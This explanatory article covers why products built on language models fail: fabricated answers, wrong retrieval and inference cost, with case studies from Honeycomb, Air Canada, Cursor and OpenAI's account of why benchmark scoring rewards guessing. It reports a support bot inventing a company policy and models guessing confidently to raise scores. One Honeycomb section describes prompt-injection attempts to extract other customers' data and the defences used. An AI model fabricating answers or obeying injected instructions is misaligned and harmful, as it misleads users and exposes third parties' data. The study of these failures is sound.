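# Reliability problems of large language models in production: fabricated outputs, retrieval quality and cost of inference

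## What GPT-3 offered developers and where products built on it failed

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large collection of writing, that continues text. It can answer questions, summarise documents or write code because a developer can pose each of these tasks as a text to continue. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI published in May 2020, was the first such model that hundreds of outside companies built products on. These companies soon ran into three problems, which have persisted since GPT-3 in changed form. The model produced false statements in a confident tone. The search systems that developers added to supply it with facts often found the wrong documents. And each answer took so much computation that the bill could threaten the business.

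### The model and its interface

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. The team trained models of eight sizes, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on text that came mostly from web pages, with books and Wikipedia added. GPT-3 interested developers because it could take on a new task without further training. Until then, a company that wanted software to sort complaints or extract dates usually had to collect thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, a developer wrote a handful of examples into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and the model continued the pattern.

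OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers. On 11 June 2020 it opened a programming interface, or API, that let developers' software send text over the internet and receive a continuation. OpenAI (2020) called this "text in, text out". The company admitted only selected testers at first, and said it was selling access instead of releasing the models partly because such large models were expensive to run. Customers could choose between four versions named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. Ada was the fastest and weakest, while Davinci was the slowest and best and cost 75 times as much, according to TechTalks' *What you should know about developing GPT-3 applications*. OpenAI did not at first disclose their sizes. EleutherAI, a group of researchers who build open language models, ran all four through standard tests and compared the scores with those in the GPT-3 paper. It estimated that they had about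 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, which OpenAI later confirmed.

By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, which was generating 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI dropped its waiting list that November. In January 2022 it made InstructGPT, a version trained further on human ratings of its answers, the default.

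### How GPT-3 writes

Language models process text as tokens, each of which can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token of English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both the prompt and the answer. GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. By the mid-2020s, the largest context windows were a million tokens or more.

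Engineers call the running of a trained model inference, as opposed to training. GPT-3's inference is a loop. The software cuts the prompt into tokens, and the network computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until an end marker or a length limit stops the loop. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single steps:

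P(text) = P(t1) × P(t2 | t1) × P(t3 | t1, t2) × …

Here t1, t2 and so on are the tokens in order, and the upright bar means "given".

Training adjusts the parameters to make this product of probabilities high for texts that people wrote. The only training signal, applied at each of 300 billion tokens, is a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

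No step in it compares a sentence with the world. A true statement gets a high probability only so far as people tend to write it, or things like it, in such a place. Brown and colleagues themselves named a related weakness, that the training objective "weights every token equally". In the sentence "The warranty on the pump lasts five years", the word "five" counts for as much as the word "the", although it is the only word the customer needs. A model that writes "two" in its place has still produced a fluent sentence in which every other token is right. (Why models guess in such a spot instead of admitting ignorance has statistical causes, which OpenAI's researchers set out in 2025.)

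GPT-3 was useful because plausible text is often true. Given some sample questions and answers but no documents to consult, it correctly answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, but only 29.9% of those in Natural Questions, another standard set. Brown and colleagues suggested that Natural Questions leans towards very fine-grained details from Wikipedia, which may have exceeded what the model could hold. An older system that first searched 21 million documents scored 44.5% on the same set. It had the advantage of extra training on that set, but the comparison still shows why developers with detailed factual questions turned to search.

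Developers call invented statements hallucinations, confabulations or fabrications, often interchangeably. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) used "hallucinates" for making up facts. Some researchers make finer distinctions. The subtitle of *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), for example, lists confabulation beside "semantic illusion" and "expressed uncertainty". Here, fabrication is the general term for a false or unsupported statement that the model gives with no sign of doubt. Confabulation is used more narrowly for an arbitrary wrong answer, which tends to change when the user repeats the question. An error that stays the same each time suggests that the model has learned something false. Abstention means that the model answers that it does not know.

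### One question through a manuals bot

By March 2021, OpenAI offered an "Answers endpoint", which searched a developer's documents, added the relevant passages to the prompt and had GPT-3 complete the answer. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), after the 2020 paper *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. OpenAI suggested customer support bots as a use. A dishwasher company, for example, might want a bot that answers customers' questions from its manuals.

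The search step was unavoidable in 2021 because forty manuals of 20,000 words each come to more than a million tokens, about five hundred times what GPT-3's context window could hold. The largest context windows of late 2026 could hold all forty manuals, but the company would pay to process a million tokens with every question.

A customer writes, "My D310 shows E14. Can I reset it myself?" The correct answer is on one page of the D310 manual. E14 means there is water in the base of the machine, and the customer should turn off the tap and call a technician.

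Before launch, the developers have cut the manuals into passages and computed an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The bot computes an embedding for the question and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. The first problem is that the manual for the older D300 also has a page on E14, but on that machine the code means a clogged filter, which the owner can clean. The two pages share their subject and most of their words, so their embeddings are nearly the same, and the wrong page ranks first.

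The 2024 practitioners' guide *What We've Learned From A Year of Building with LLMs* warns that embeddings capture general similarity well but may struggle with names, acronyms and identifiers, for which plain keyword search works better. *Creating a Taxonomy for Retrieval Augmented Generation Applications* (2024) ranks retrieval as the most frequent point of failure in retrieval-augmented systems.

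The bot then pastes the passage into the prompt and instructs GPT-3 to answer only from that text. GPT-3 replies that the customer should clean the filter and then hold the start button for five seconds. The filter advice matches the passage, but the search had retrieved the wrong page. The second problem is fabrication, since none of the manuals mentions five seconds. Instructions for household appliances very often contain such a phrase, which makes it a probable continuation.

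Better search would fix only the first of these errors. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people check GPT-3's and InstructGPT's answers on tasks where the output should contain only information from the supplied text, such as summaries and questions about a given passage. GPT-3 added information in 41% of cases, and InstructGPT, the version trained on human ratings, still did so in 21%. The measure counts any added detail, true or not. Telling the model to abstain when the passage lacks the answer is not enough either. Practitioners found in 2024 that a model asked to extract a missing detail from a document may confidently return one anyway.

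The third problem is the cost and delay of inference, which arise whether or not the answer is right. Three passages of 300 tokens each, 200 tokens of instructions, a 20-token question and an 80-token answer add up to 1,200 tokens, and OpenAI charged for the prompt as well as the output. At 10,000 questions a day, that is 12 million tokens, of which customers read only the 800,000 in the answers. GPT-3 has to run once for each token of the answer, so the time it takes to write an answer grows in proportion to the answer's length, and the search adds a delay before the first word. Token counts are harder to predict with newer models, because many of them generate reasoning tokens before the visible answer. OpenAI bills these as output, although the customer never sees them.

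The three problems are hard to treat because a remedy for one tends to aggravate another. If developers fetch ten passages instead of three, the right page is more likely to be among them, but the prompt costs nearly three times as much and contains more irrelevant text for the model to draw on. A smaller model is cheaper but makes more mistakes. Matt Shumer, whose company OthersideAI sold writing tools built on GPT-3, told TechTalks in 2021 that he got a task working on Davinci first, then tried to move it to the smaller Curie, which typically meant adding more examples to the prompt. The longer prompts offset part of the saving from the cheaper model.

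### Why a good demonstration is weak evidence

In the summer of 2020, the first testers of GPT-3 published a series of striking demonstrations. A designer built a tool that turned short descriptions into working code for a graphics program, and a student got many correct answers to physics questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to cool the excitement by writing that the model "sometimes makes very silly mistakes". The newsletter article *Generation Text* reported both the demonstrations and Altman's remark.

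Both impressions can be accurate. If the manuals bot answers 3% of questions wrongly, a presenter who asks it 20 questions in front of the board has a 54% chance (0.97 to the 20th power) of seeing no errors. A run of 100 questions without a mistake would happen about one time in twenty. If the company then puts the bot on its website and 10,000 customers a day each ask it one question, about 300 of them will get a wrong answer, some while dealing with a leaking machine.

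Three per cent is below the usual rate of factual inconsistency, which the 2024 guide put at 5 to 10%. The guide also reported that, according to model providers, getting below 2% was difficult even for simple tasks such as summarising. At 2%, this bot would still give 200 wrong answers a day.

The calculation also overstates what the demonstration shows, because it assumes that the presenter's questions resemble the customers', which they seldom do. Developers test with complete sentences about things they know to be in the manuals, whereas customers misspell the model number, ask two things at once or own a machine that the company stopped making years ago. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, built three RAG systems, for research, education and biomedicine, and concluded that "validation of a RAG system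 is only feasible during operation". If they are right, the manuals bot cannot be properly tested until customers are using it.

The company also can't pick out the 300 bad answers, because they read just like the 9,700 good ones. The model's probabilities are little help, since they measure how likely a wording is and can be high for a false statement. A person therefore has to check the answers, which limits how far the product can grow. Brown and colleagues described the same limit in 2020, when they considered whether propagandists might use GPT-3 to run fake accounts. They reasoned that a bot whose output was reliable 99% of the time would still need a person to filter it.

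Whether an error does harm depends largely on who reads the output first. A novelist who asks for ten plot ideas can discard nine without loss, and much early use of GPT-3 was of this kind. Ouyang and colleagues categorised a sample of the prompts that customers had entered on OpenAI's trial page. They found that 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, while only 2.6% asked a question about a supplied text, as a bot that answers questions from product manuals must do. A customer using such a bot has no second answer to compare with the first, and may not notice an error because they don't already know the answer.

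The first of the ten cases below, a query assistant from the software company Honeycomb, involves all three problems. The other nine cover fabrication (OpenAI's account of guessing, a re-test of detection methods, legal research tools), retrieval (OpenAI's first embeddings, the LIMIT test, search by agents) and cost (AI Dungeon, serving software, GitHub Copilot). For each case there are public figures on error rates, search scores or prices, which provide evidence that a demonstration can't.

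## Honeycomb's query assistant: three problems in one product

Honeycomb, an American company, sells software that helps engineers find out why their systems are slow or failing. Customers' programs send Honeycomb records of the requests they handle, with fields such as the service name, the time taken and any error message, and engineers search those records with queries. Newcomers found the queries hard to write, and those who struggled tended to stop using the product. On 3 May 2023 Honeycomb (2023) released Query Assistant, an experimental feature that turned a question in English into a query. Phillip Carter, a product manager who helped build it, wrote a frank account of the work later that month in Honeycomb's *All the Hard Stuff Nobody Talks About when Building Products with LLMs*.

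A user types, for example, "Which service has the highest latency?" (latency is the time a system takes to respond). Honeycomb's software puts the question into a prompt with an explanation of what a Honeycomb query consists of, the customer's field names, several worked examples and any query already on the screen. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo returns a short structured text, which for this question might specify the 99th percentile of the field "duration_ms", grouped by "service.name", largest first. Ordinary code then checks that text, repairs it where it can, runs the query and shows the result in the same form that users fill in by hand.

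The model writes the query and the database supplies the numbers, so the result cannot contain invented figures. However, the model can still write a query that answers a different question from the one the user asked.

### More fields than the prompt could hold

The model can reliably use a customer's real field names only if they are in the prompt, and some customers had more than 5,000 fields. At four tokens a name, 5,000 names would take 20,000 tokens, but GPT-3.5-turbo's context window held about 4,000. Honeycomb also could not know in advance which fields a question would need.

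Carter's team considered four workarounds. It could turn the feature off for customers with too many fields. It could split the list of fields into chunks, send them to the model in parallel and keep the most relevant result, but a query might need fields from two chunks. It could call the model several times in a row, using another part of the list each time to refine the query. Or it could use embeddings to select the fields closest to the question, which Carter described as having to "pray to the dot product gods". The dot product is a common measure of how close two embeddings are.

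Honeycomb launched its query assistant with none of the four. Customers seldom queried old data, so the engineers included only fields that had received data in the past seven days. This usually brought the list under the limit without an extra call to the model. When the list was still too long, the software truncated it, and the feature worked only if the right fields were still included.

Honeycomb's *Improving LLMs in Production With Observability* explains why the team postponed embeddings. A system to manage them would have delayed the release, and some customers might have objected to an outside database company storing their field names. The team also guessed that customers with very many fields were experienced and would hardly use the assistant, but those customers used it most. Requests clustered at just over 1,000, around 2,500 and around 4,000 tokens, and in the largest group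 the software might have been cutting out fields that the query needed. Honeycomb then added embeddings.

Honeycomb built a simple search that kept the embeddings in Redis, a common data store, and compared them with a few lines of its own code, as Carter explained in a comment on a developer's blog post, *Lessons after a half-billion GPT tokens*. The search often returned useless fields, but a large enough selection usually also contained the right ones, and the model could pick them out. ZenML's *Natural Language Query Interface with Production LLM Integration* (2023), a software vendor's summary of a talk by Carter, gives the size of the selection as about 50 fields.

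The blog post's author, chief technology officer of the startup Truss, had given up on the same technique. Truss searched documents for passages on about 50 categories, of which perhaps a fifth applied to any one document. The search also returned passages for categories that didn't apply, and the model too often invented something from them. Honeycomb had an easier problem, because customers usually ask about fields that exist in their data.

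A larger context window did not solve the problem in 2023. Honeycomb tried a version of Anthropic's model Claude that could take in 100,000 tokens, enough for a full list of fields. With the full list, the model was several times slower and fabricated more often than with a shorter list retrieved with embeddings.

### Slow answers and broken queries

GPT-3.5-turbo took between two and more than 15 seconds to produce a query, and GPT-4 was too slow to use. According to Honeycomb's later review, *So We Shipped an AI Product. Did it Work?* (2023), the average at launch was about five seconds, but the slowest 1% of requests took 30 seconds or more and often timed out. By October 2023 the average had halved, which Honeycomb credited to OpenAI's improvements to its service.

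The delays ruled out chaining, in which the output of one call to the model becomes the input of the next. Carter also objected that if each call succeeds 90% of the time, five in a row succeed only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). He conceded that developers can reduce this drop by tuning each prompt, but Honeycomb's trials of chaining brought no tangible improvement.

The team got further by changing the prompt. Instructions with no examples did not work, one example worked poorly, and several worked well. When the team added "Let's think step by step", which makes a model write out its reasoning first, the model was less likely to produce a query for a vague question. Many questions were vague, and some users typed only "slow".

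Honeycomb did not test why examples worked best, but two reasons are plausible. The query format was the company's own, so the model had probably seen little of it in training, and examples show a format more exactly than a description does. Examples also show the model what to do with a poor question. After reading several questions, each followed by a query, a model is likely to write another query, whereas a model that reasons aloud about "slow" may well conclude that the request is unclear. Honeycomb preferred a rough query to none because the user could correct it.

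Many queries still failed to run. Some were sorted by a quantity that they did not calculate. Others listed so many calculations that the output broke off at the 150-token limit. The engineers grouped the failures by question, output and error message, and found that ordinary code could repair many of them. For example, if the model gave a field to the COUNT operator, which takes none, the code deleted the field.

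Honeycomb initially aimed for 75% of requests over seven days to run without an error, a modest target compared with the 95% or more that most services aim for. It raised the target to 80% after the first repairs. Honeycomb later reported that the success rate had risen by nearly 15% since launch, and ZenML's summary gives a rate of about 94%.

These figures count queries that ran, whether or not they were right. Looking back on the project in the podcast episode *Ep. #79, AI and Otel* from o11ycast, Carter described queries that gave two fields to the operator for counting distinct values, which allows only one. The code kept the first field that did not contain text. "What's the worst that's going to happen?" Carter said. Such a query counted as a success even if the user had meant the other field. In another case, a user asked for something that had "failed", and the query ran without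 that condition. Honeycomb found the error only because the user clicked "no" in a feedback box.

### Limiting the damage

Query Assistant's input box was also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone types instructions to the model where the developer expects a question. The model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably distinguish between them. Carter called the problem unsolved. Several people had already tried to use Query Assistant to get information about other customers.

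Honeycomb assumed that some attacks would succeed and limited what they could achieve. The model had no connection to the company's databases. Software checked the format of its output before anything ran, and limits on length and daily use slowed anyone experimenting with attacks. The company also left out a chat window, partly because a conversation lets an attacker adjust the wording after each reply.

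Carter put most weight on a simpler rule. The model's output had to be harmless and easy to undo, and it could never set off an alert on an engineer's phone. The programmer Simon Willison singled out this part of the design as "particularly smart" (Willison (2023), in *All the Hard Stuff Nobody Talks About when Building Products with LLMs*).

The same rule limits the damage from unintentional mistakes. A bad query reads some records and draws an unhelpful chart, but it doesn't change the customer's data or set off an alert. The user sees the query in the familiar form and can change a field and run it again. Honeycomb could therefore release a feature that it expected to fail on up to a quarter of requests, and learn from the failures. Honeycomb also let customers turn the feature off.

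### What it cost and who used it

By October 2023 an average request used about 1,800 tokens of prompt and 100 of output, and Honeycomb's bill from OpenAI averaged $30 a month. Storing the embeddings cost more, at about $100 for each Redis server. Honeycomb put the total at a few hundred dollars a month, and estimated that GPT-4 would have cost less than $1,000 a month. It had shortened its prompts mainly because of OpenAI's rate limit of 90,000 tokens a minute, which would have allowed only 22 requests of 4,000 tokens a minute across all customers.

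Honeycomb attributed the small bill to its choice of model and its short outputs, but low use must have been another reason. According to ZenML, Carter had projected costs of about $100,000 a year from the million queries that customers wrote by hand each month, or roughly 0.8 cents a request. At that rate, $30 would pay for fewer than 4,000 requests a month. Shorter prompts would raise the number, but hardly to a million. The projection is second-hand, and the same summary includes a GPT-4 estimate of tens of millions of dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with Honeycomb's own figures.

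Among teams that were already writing queries, 82% of those on the two most expensive plans had tried the assistant, against 39% of those on the free plan, whom Honeycomb had most wanted to reach. Many had not noticed the box. New users relied on it heavily on their first day and hardly at all after a week. Honeycomb took this as a sign that they had learned to write queries themselves, and compared new teams that had used the assistant with new teams that had not:

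| Share of new teams that | Used the assistant | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| still wrote queries by hand in week six | 26.5% | 4.5% |
| created a complex query | 33% | 15.7% |
| saved queries to a shared board | 11% | 3.6% |
| set up an alert | 5.8% | 3.6% |

Honeycomb called these correlations. The first row could reflect early interest in the product, since a team that explores it in the first days is more likely both to try the assistant and to stay. The second row may include complex queries that the assistant itself produced, since Honeycomb designed it to do so. Only an experiment that offered the assistant to some new teams at random could show how much of the difference it caused.

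### Two support bots whose errors became company policy

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about C$1,640 and applied for the reduction within a week. After months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link, but the parties could not agree on a refund.

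Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the company's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

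The ruling's legal weight is modest. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

The Air Canada decision does not show that a language model fabricated the chatbot's answer, although commentators often cite the case as an example of this, as does an executive quoted in *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025). Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The answer may have been a sentence that an employee wrote and nobody updated. The case does show that a company can be liable for its chatbot's wrong answer, whatever the technology.

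There is no such doubt about Cursor, a coding assistant made by the American company Anysphere. In April 2025 users found that Cursor logged them out when they switched between computers. According to eWeek, those who wrote to customer support received an email signed "Sam" saying that Cursor "is designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". Users posted the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then confirmed on Reddit that the company had no such policy and that the answer had come from "a front-line AI support bot". A security update had caused the logouts. The company refunded affected users and began to label support replies written by AI.

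Sam's explanation was convincing because users really were being logged out, and many software companies limit the number of devices.

### When users can catch the error

Cursor's customers could not look the answer up, because only the company knew its policy and the bot was answering on the company's behalf. They learned the truth because enough of them shared their experiences in public to get a founder's attention. Labelling the replies warns customers to be sceptical but gives them nothing to check the answer against.

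Moffatt, by contrast, could have checked the answer, since the correct rule was one click away. Moffatt even phoned Air Canada the same day to ask how large the discount would be, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the ban on applying after the trip. A link protects only customers who already suspect a mistake, and Moffatt had no reason to. By the time the error came to light, Moffatt had already taken the flights.

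Query Assistant's users see the evidence as they work, because the query appears above the chart, but they may not be able to judge it. Carter said in the o11ycast episode that newcomers may not be the best judges of what makes a good query for their question, and Honeycomb had built the feature for newcomers. A new engineer may accept a chart that uses the wrong duration field, an error an experienced colleague would see at once. The undo button does not help someone who has not noticed the error, or who has already restarted the wrong service because of the chart. Honeycomb's design keeps the direct harm from a mistake close to zero, but the harm from believing it depends on what the user does next.

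A support bot can use part of this design. The dishwasher company's manuals bot could show the page it used, with the model number at the top. The owner of a D310 would then have a fair chance of noticing a page for the D300. The invented five seconds would be harder to catch, because the customer would have to read the page and notice that the instruction was missing. Hamel Husain, a consultant who worked on Query Assistant with Carter, recommended citations in the same podcast because people have to check a model's output. Citations help less when a bot answers questions about refunds or contracts, because customers may act on the answer without opening the source. For those questions, the company has to check the answer before sending it or be prepared to honour it.

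Honeycomb has since moved towards products that are harder to check. In 2023 Carter wrote that the company had "absolutely no desire" to have an AI agent working in its infrastructure. In May 2026 it launched Canvas Agent for its customers (Honeycomb, 2026). When an alert goes off, the agent gathers data, tests hypotheses and proposes a remedy before an engineer has opened a laptop, according to APMdigest's *Honeycomb Releases New Agent Observability Features*. An engineer who wants to check the proposal has to retrace the agent's investigation, rather than read one short query as with Query Assistant, which remains available.

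## Why models guess: OpenAI's 2025 explanation and its tests

Cursor's support bot invented a policy when it could have replied that it did not know why the software was logging users out. In 2021, researchers attributed many false answers to models repeating false things people had written. In September 2025, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech argued that this is only part of the cause. In their account, a model would invent facts even if all its training text were true, and the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing.

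### Larger models repeated more misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

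Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. One question asked what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The version with 6.7 billion parameters answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

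Lin and colleagues called such answers imitative falsehoods. People often write about the seven years of bad luck, and a larger model learns this pattern better. GPT-3 also answered that 1,241 times 123 is 14,812, when the correct product is 152,643. But that error is a failure to learn multiplication, and such failures should become rarer as models grow.

The 58% doesn't show how models do on ordinary questions, because the researchers looked for hard ones. They discarded draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and used what they had learned to write 380 more. The evidence for the trend with size is stronger. When they changed one to three words in a question to turn it into plain trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so odd phrasing does not explain the trend.

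TruthfulQA counted "No comment" as truthful, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured the share of answers that were both true and informative. The best GPT-3 result on this measure was 21%, compared with 87% for a human participant. Changing the prompt made GPT-3 considerably more or less truthful but hardly changed the share of answers that were both true and informative. The prompt that made it more truthful had mostly replaced false answers with uninformative ones.

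Further training helped more. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings, gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. *WebGPT* (2021) described versions of GPT-3 that were trained on human feedback and could also search the web. The larger of these models gave more true and informative answers, but the result does not show whether the feedback or the web search reversed the trend.

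### Why true training text is not enough

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Popular misconceptions cannot explain these errors, because hardly anyone has written about his birthday. The answers were wrong and changed each time, which makes them confabulations in the narrower sense.

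The explanation begins with the base model, which has been through pretraining (learning to predict a large body of text) but not the later training on human ratings. Suppose all of this text is true. The plausible statements the model could write fall into a set V of valid statements, including "I don't know", and a set E of false ones.

Kalai and colleagues show that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from false ones. They do this by turning the model into a judge. The judge faces a test in which half the statements come from true text and half are random picks from E. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. For any base model,

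share of false output ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is a correction for poor calibration, explained below.

The proof deals separately with the judge's two kinds of mistake:

- **Accepting a false statement.** By the judge's rule, the model writes this statement with a probability above 1/|E|. In the test, the statement has a share of only 1/(2|E|), because the false half is spread evenly over all of E. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's false output as to the judge's error rate.
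- **Rejecting a true statement.** Suppose the judge rejects 30% of true text. This adds 15 points to its error rate, since true text is half the test. A calibrated model also gives about 30% of its probability to statements below the judge's cut-off. The valid ones among them can take up very little of it, at most 1/|E| each and |V|/|E| together. Nearly all of the 30%, twice the 15 points, must go to false statements.

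An unknown birthday illustrates the formula. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are false. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one, and is wrong on half the test. The formula therefore gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

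Calibration here is a modest requirement. Kalai and colleagues compare it to a weather forecaster whose average forecast matches the share of days on which it rains. The correction δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of real text. Pretraining tends to close this gap, because a model that gave these statements too much or too little probability could reduce its training penalty by rescaling. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after further training.

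The argument does not depend on next-word prediction or on a particular type of network, but it has three important assumptions. The first is that the training text is true, though false text should only make the problem worse. The second is that the model is calibrated, which may not hold once later training begins. The third is that false statements far outnumber valid ones. A yes-or-no question has one of each, so the formula gives a floor of zero at best, and Kalai and colleagues need a separate theorem for that case.

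### Facts that appear once

The judge does well when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, or when the training text repeats a fact many times, as with the capital of France. A private person's birthday follows no pattern and is rarely repeated. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

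The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings and 200 are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. Likewise, the share of birthdays that appear only once in the training text indicates how often a question will concern a person whose birthday the text never mentions. The model has no information about those birthdays, and the floor on its error rate comes more from them than from the birthdays that appear once.

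In the exact theorem, the guaranteed minimum error rate is the share minus δ, 2/|E| and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This bound holds with 99% probability. With a million examples, the last term is 12 percentage points, so a share of 20% gives a minimum of just under 8%. With 100 million examples, the last term is only 1.5 points, so the minimum is close to 20% only for very large collections of text.

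Fabrications can also occur because a model is unsuited to its task. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though authors, libraries and other papers all repeat the titles of publications. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Counting letters is a clearer example. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials, probably because it processes tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. A better model can remove errors of this kind, but not the error about an unrecorded birthday.

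The five seconds that the manuals bot invented for the start button are similar to the birthday example. A model can't work out how long to hold the button on a D310 from general knowledge of dishwashers, and few texts besides the manual would contain the number.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it does so too rarely because of how developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with p at 1/365, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

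*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful answer may get 3 or 4 and a fair answer with fabrications 5 or 6. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so models can keep guessing even if nobody wants them to.

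The remedy they propose is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. Let t be the confidence above which a model should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2):

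| Confidence | Average score for answering | Score for "I don't know" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | 0 | Answer |

Without the penalty, the model would do better to answer in both cases.

Earlier researchers had also used penalties, usually without disclosing them to the model. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in each question of the established benchmarks, because developers can ignore a special test for fabrication. With an undisclosed penalty, some scoring rules favor a model that tends to guess and others favor one that tends to abstain. Stating the penalty lets the same model guess or abstain depending on how wrong answers are scored.

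### What happened on SimpleQA

The researchers tested the idea on SimpleQA, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2024. For *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) collected 4,326 questions on subjects from science to entertainment. The questions were hard for GPT-4, and each had a single indisputable answer. SimpleQA grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which separates wrong answers from abstentions. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SimpleQA's summary score combines the share of all questions the model answered correctly with the share of attempted questions it answered correctly.

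Companies often quote only the first share. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their work published in *Nature*, showed what this hides by comparing two small OpenAI models. They ran the test once as usual and once with an instruction to make a best guess:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
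|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the ordinary test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini had the higher summary score, about 23 to 21. It was also slightly more accurate when both models had to guess, so its lower accuracy on the ordinary test came from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge.

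They then tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered a question twice, and a further call to the same model checked whether the answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. (Many fabrication detectors also compare repeated answers.) The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
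|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
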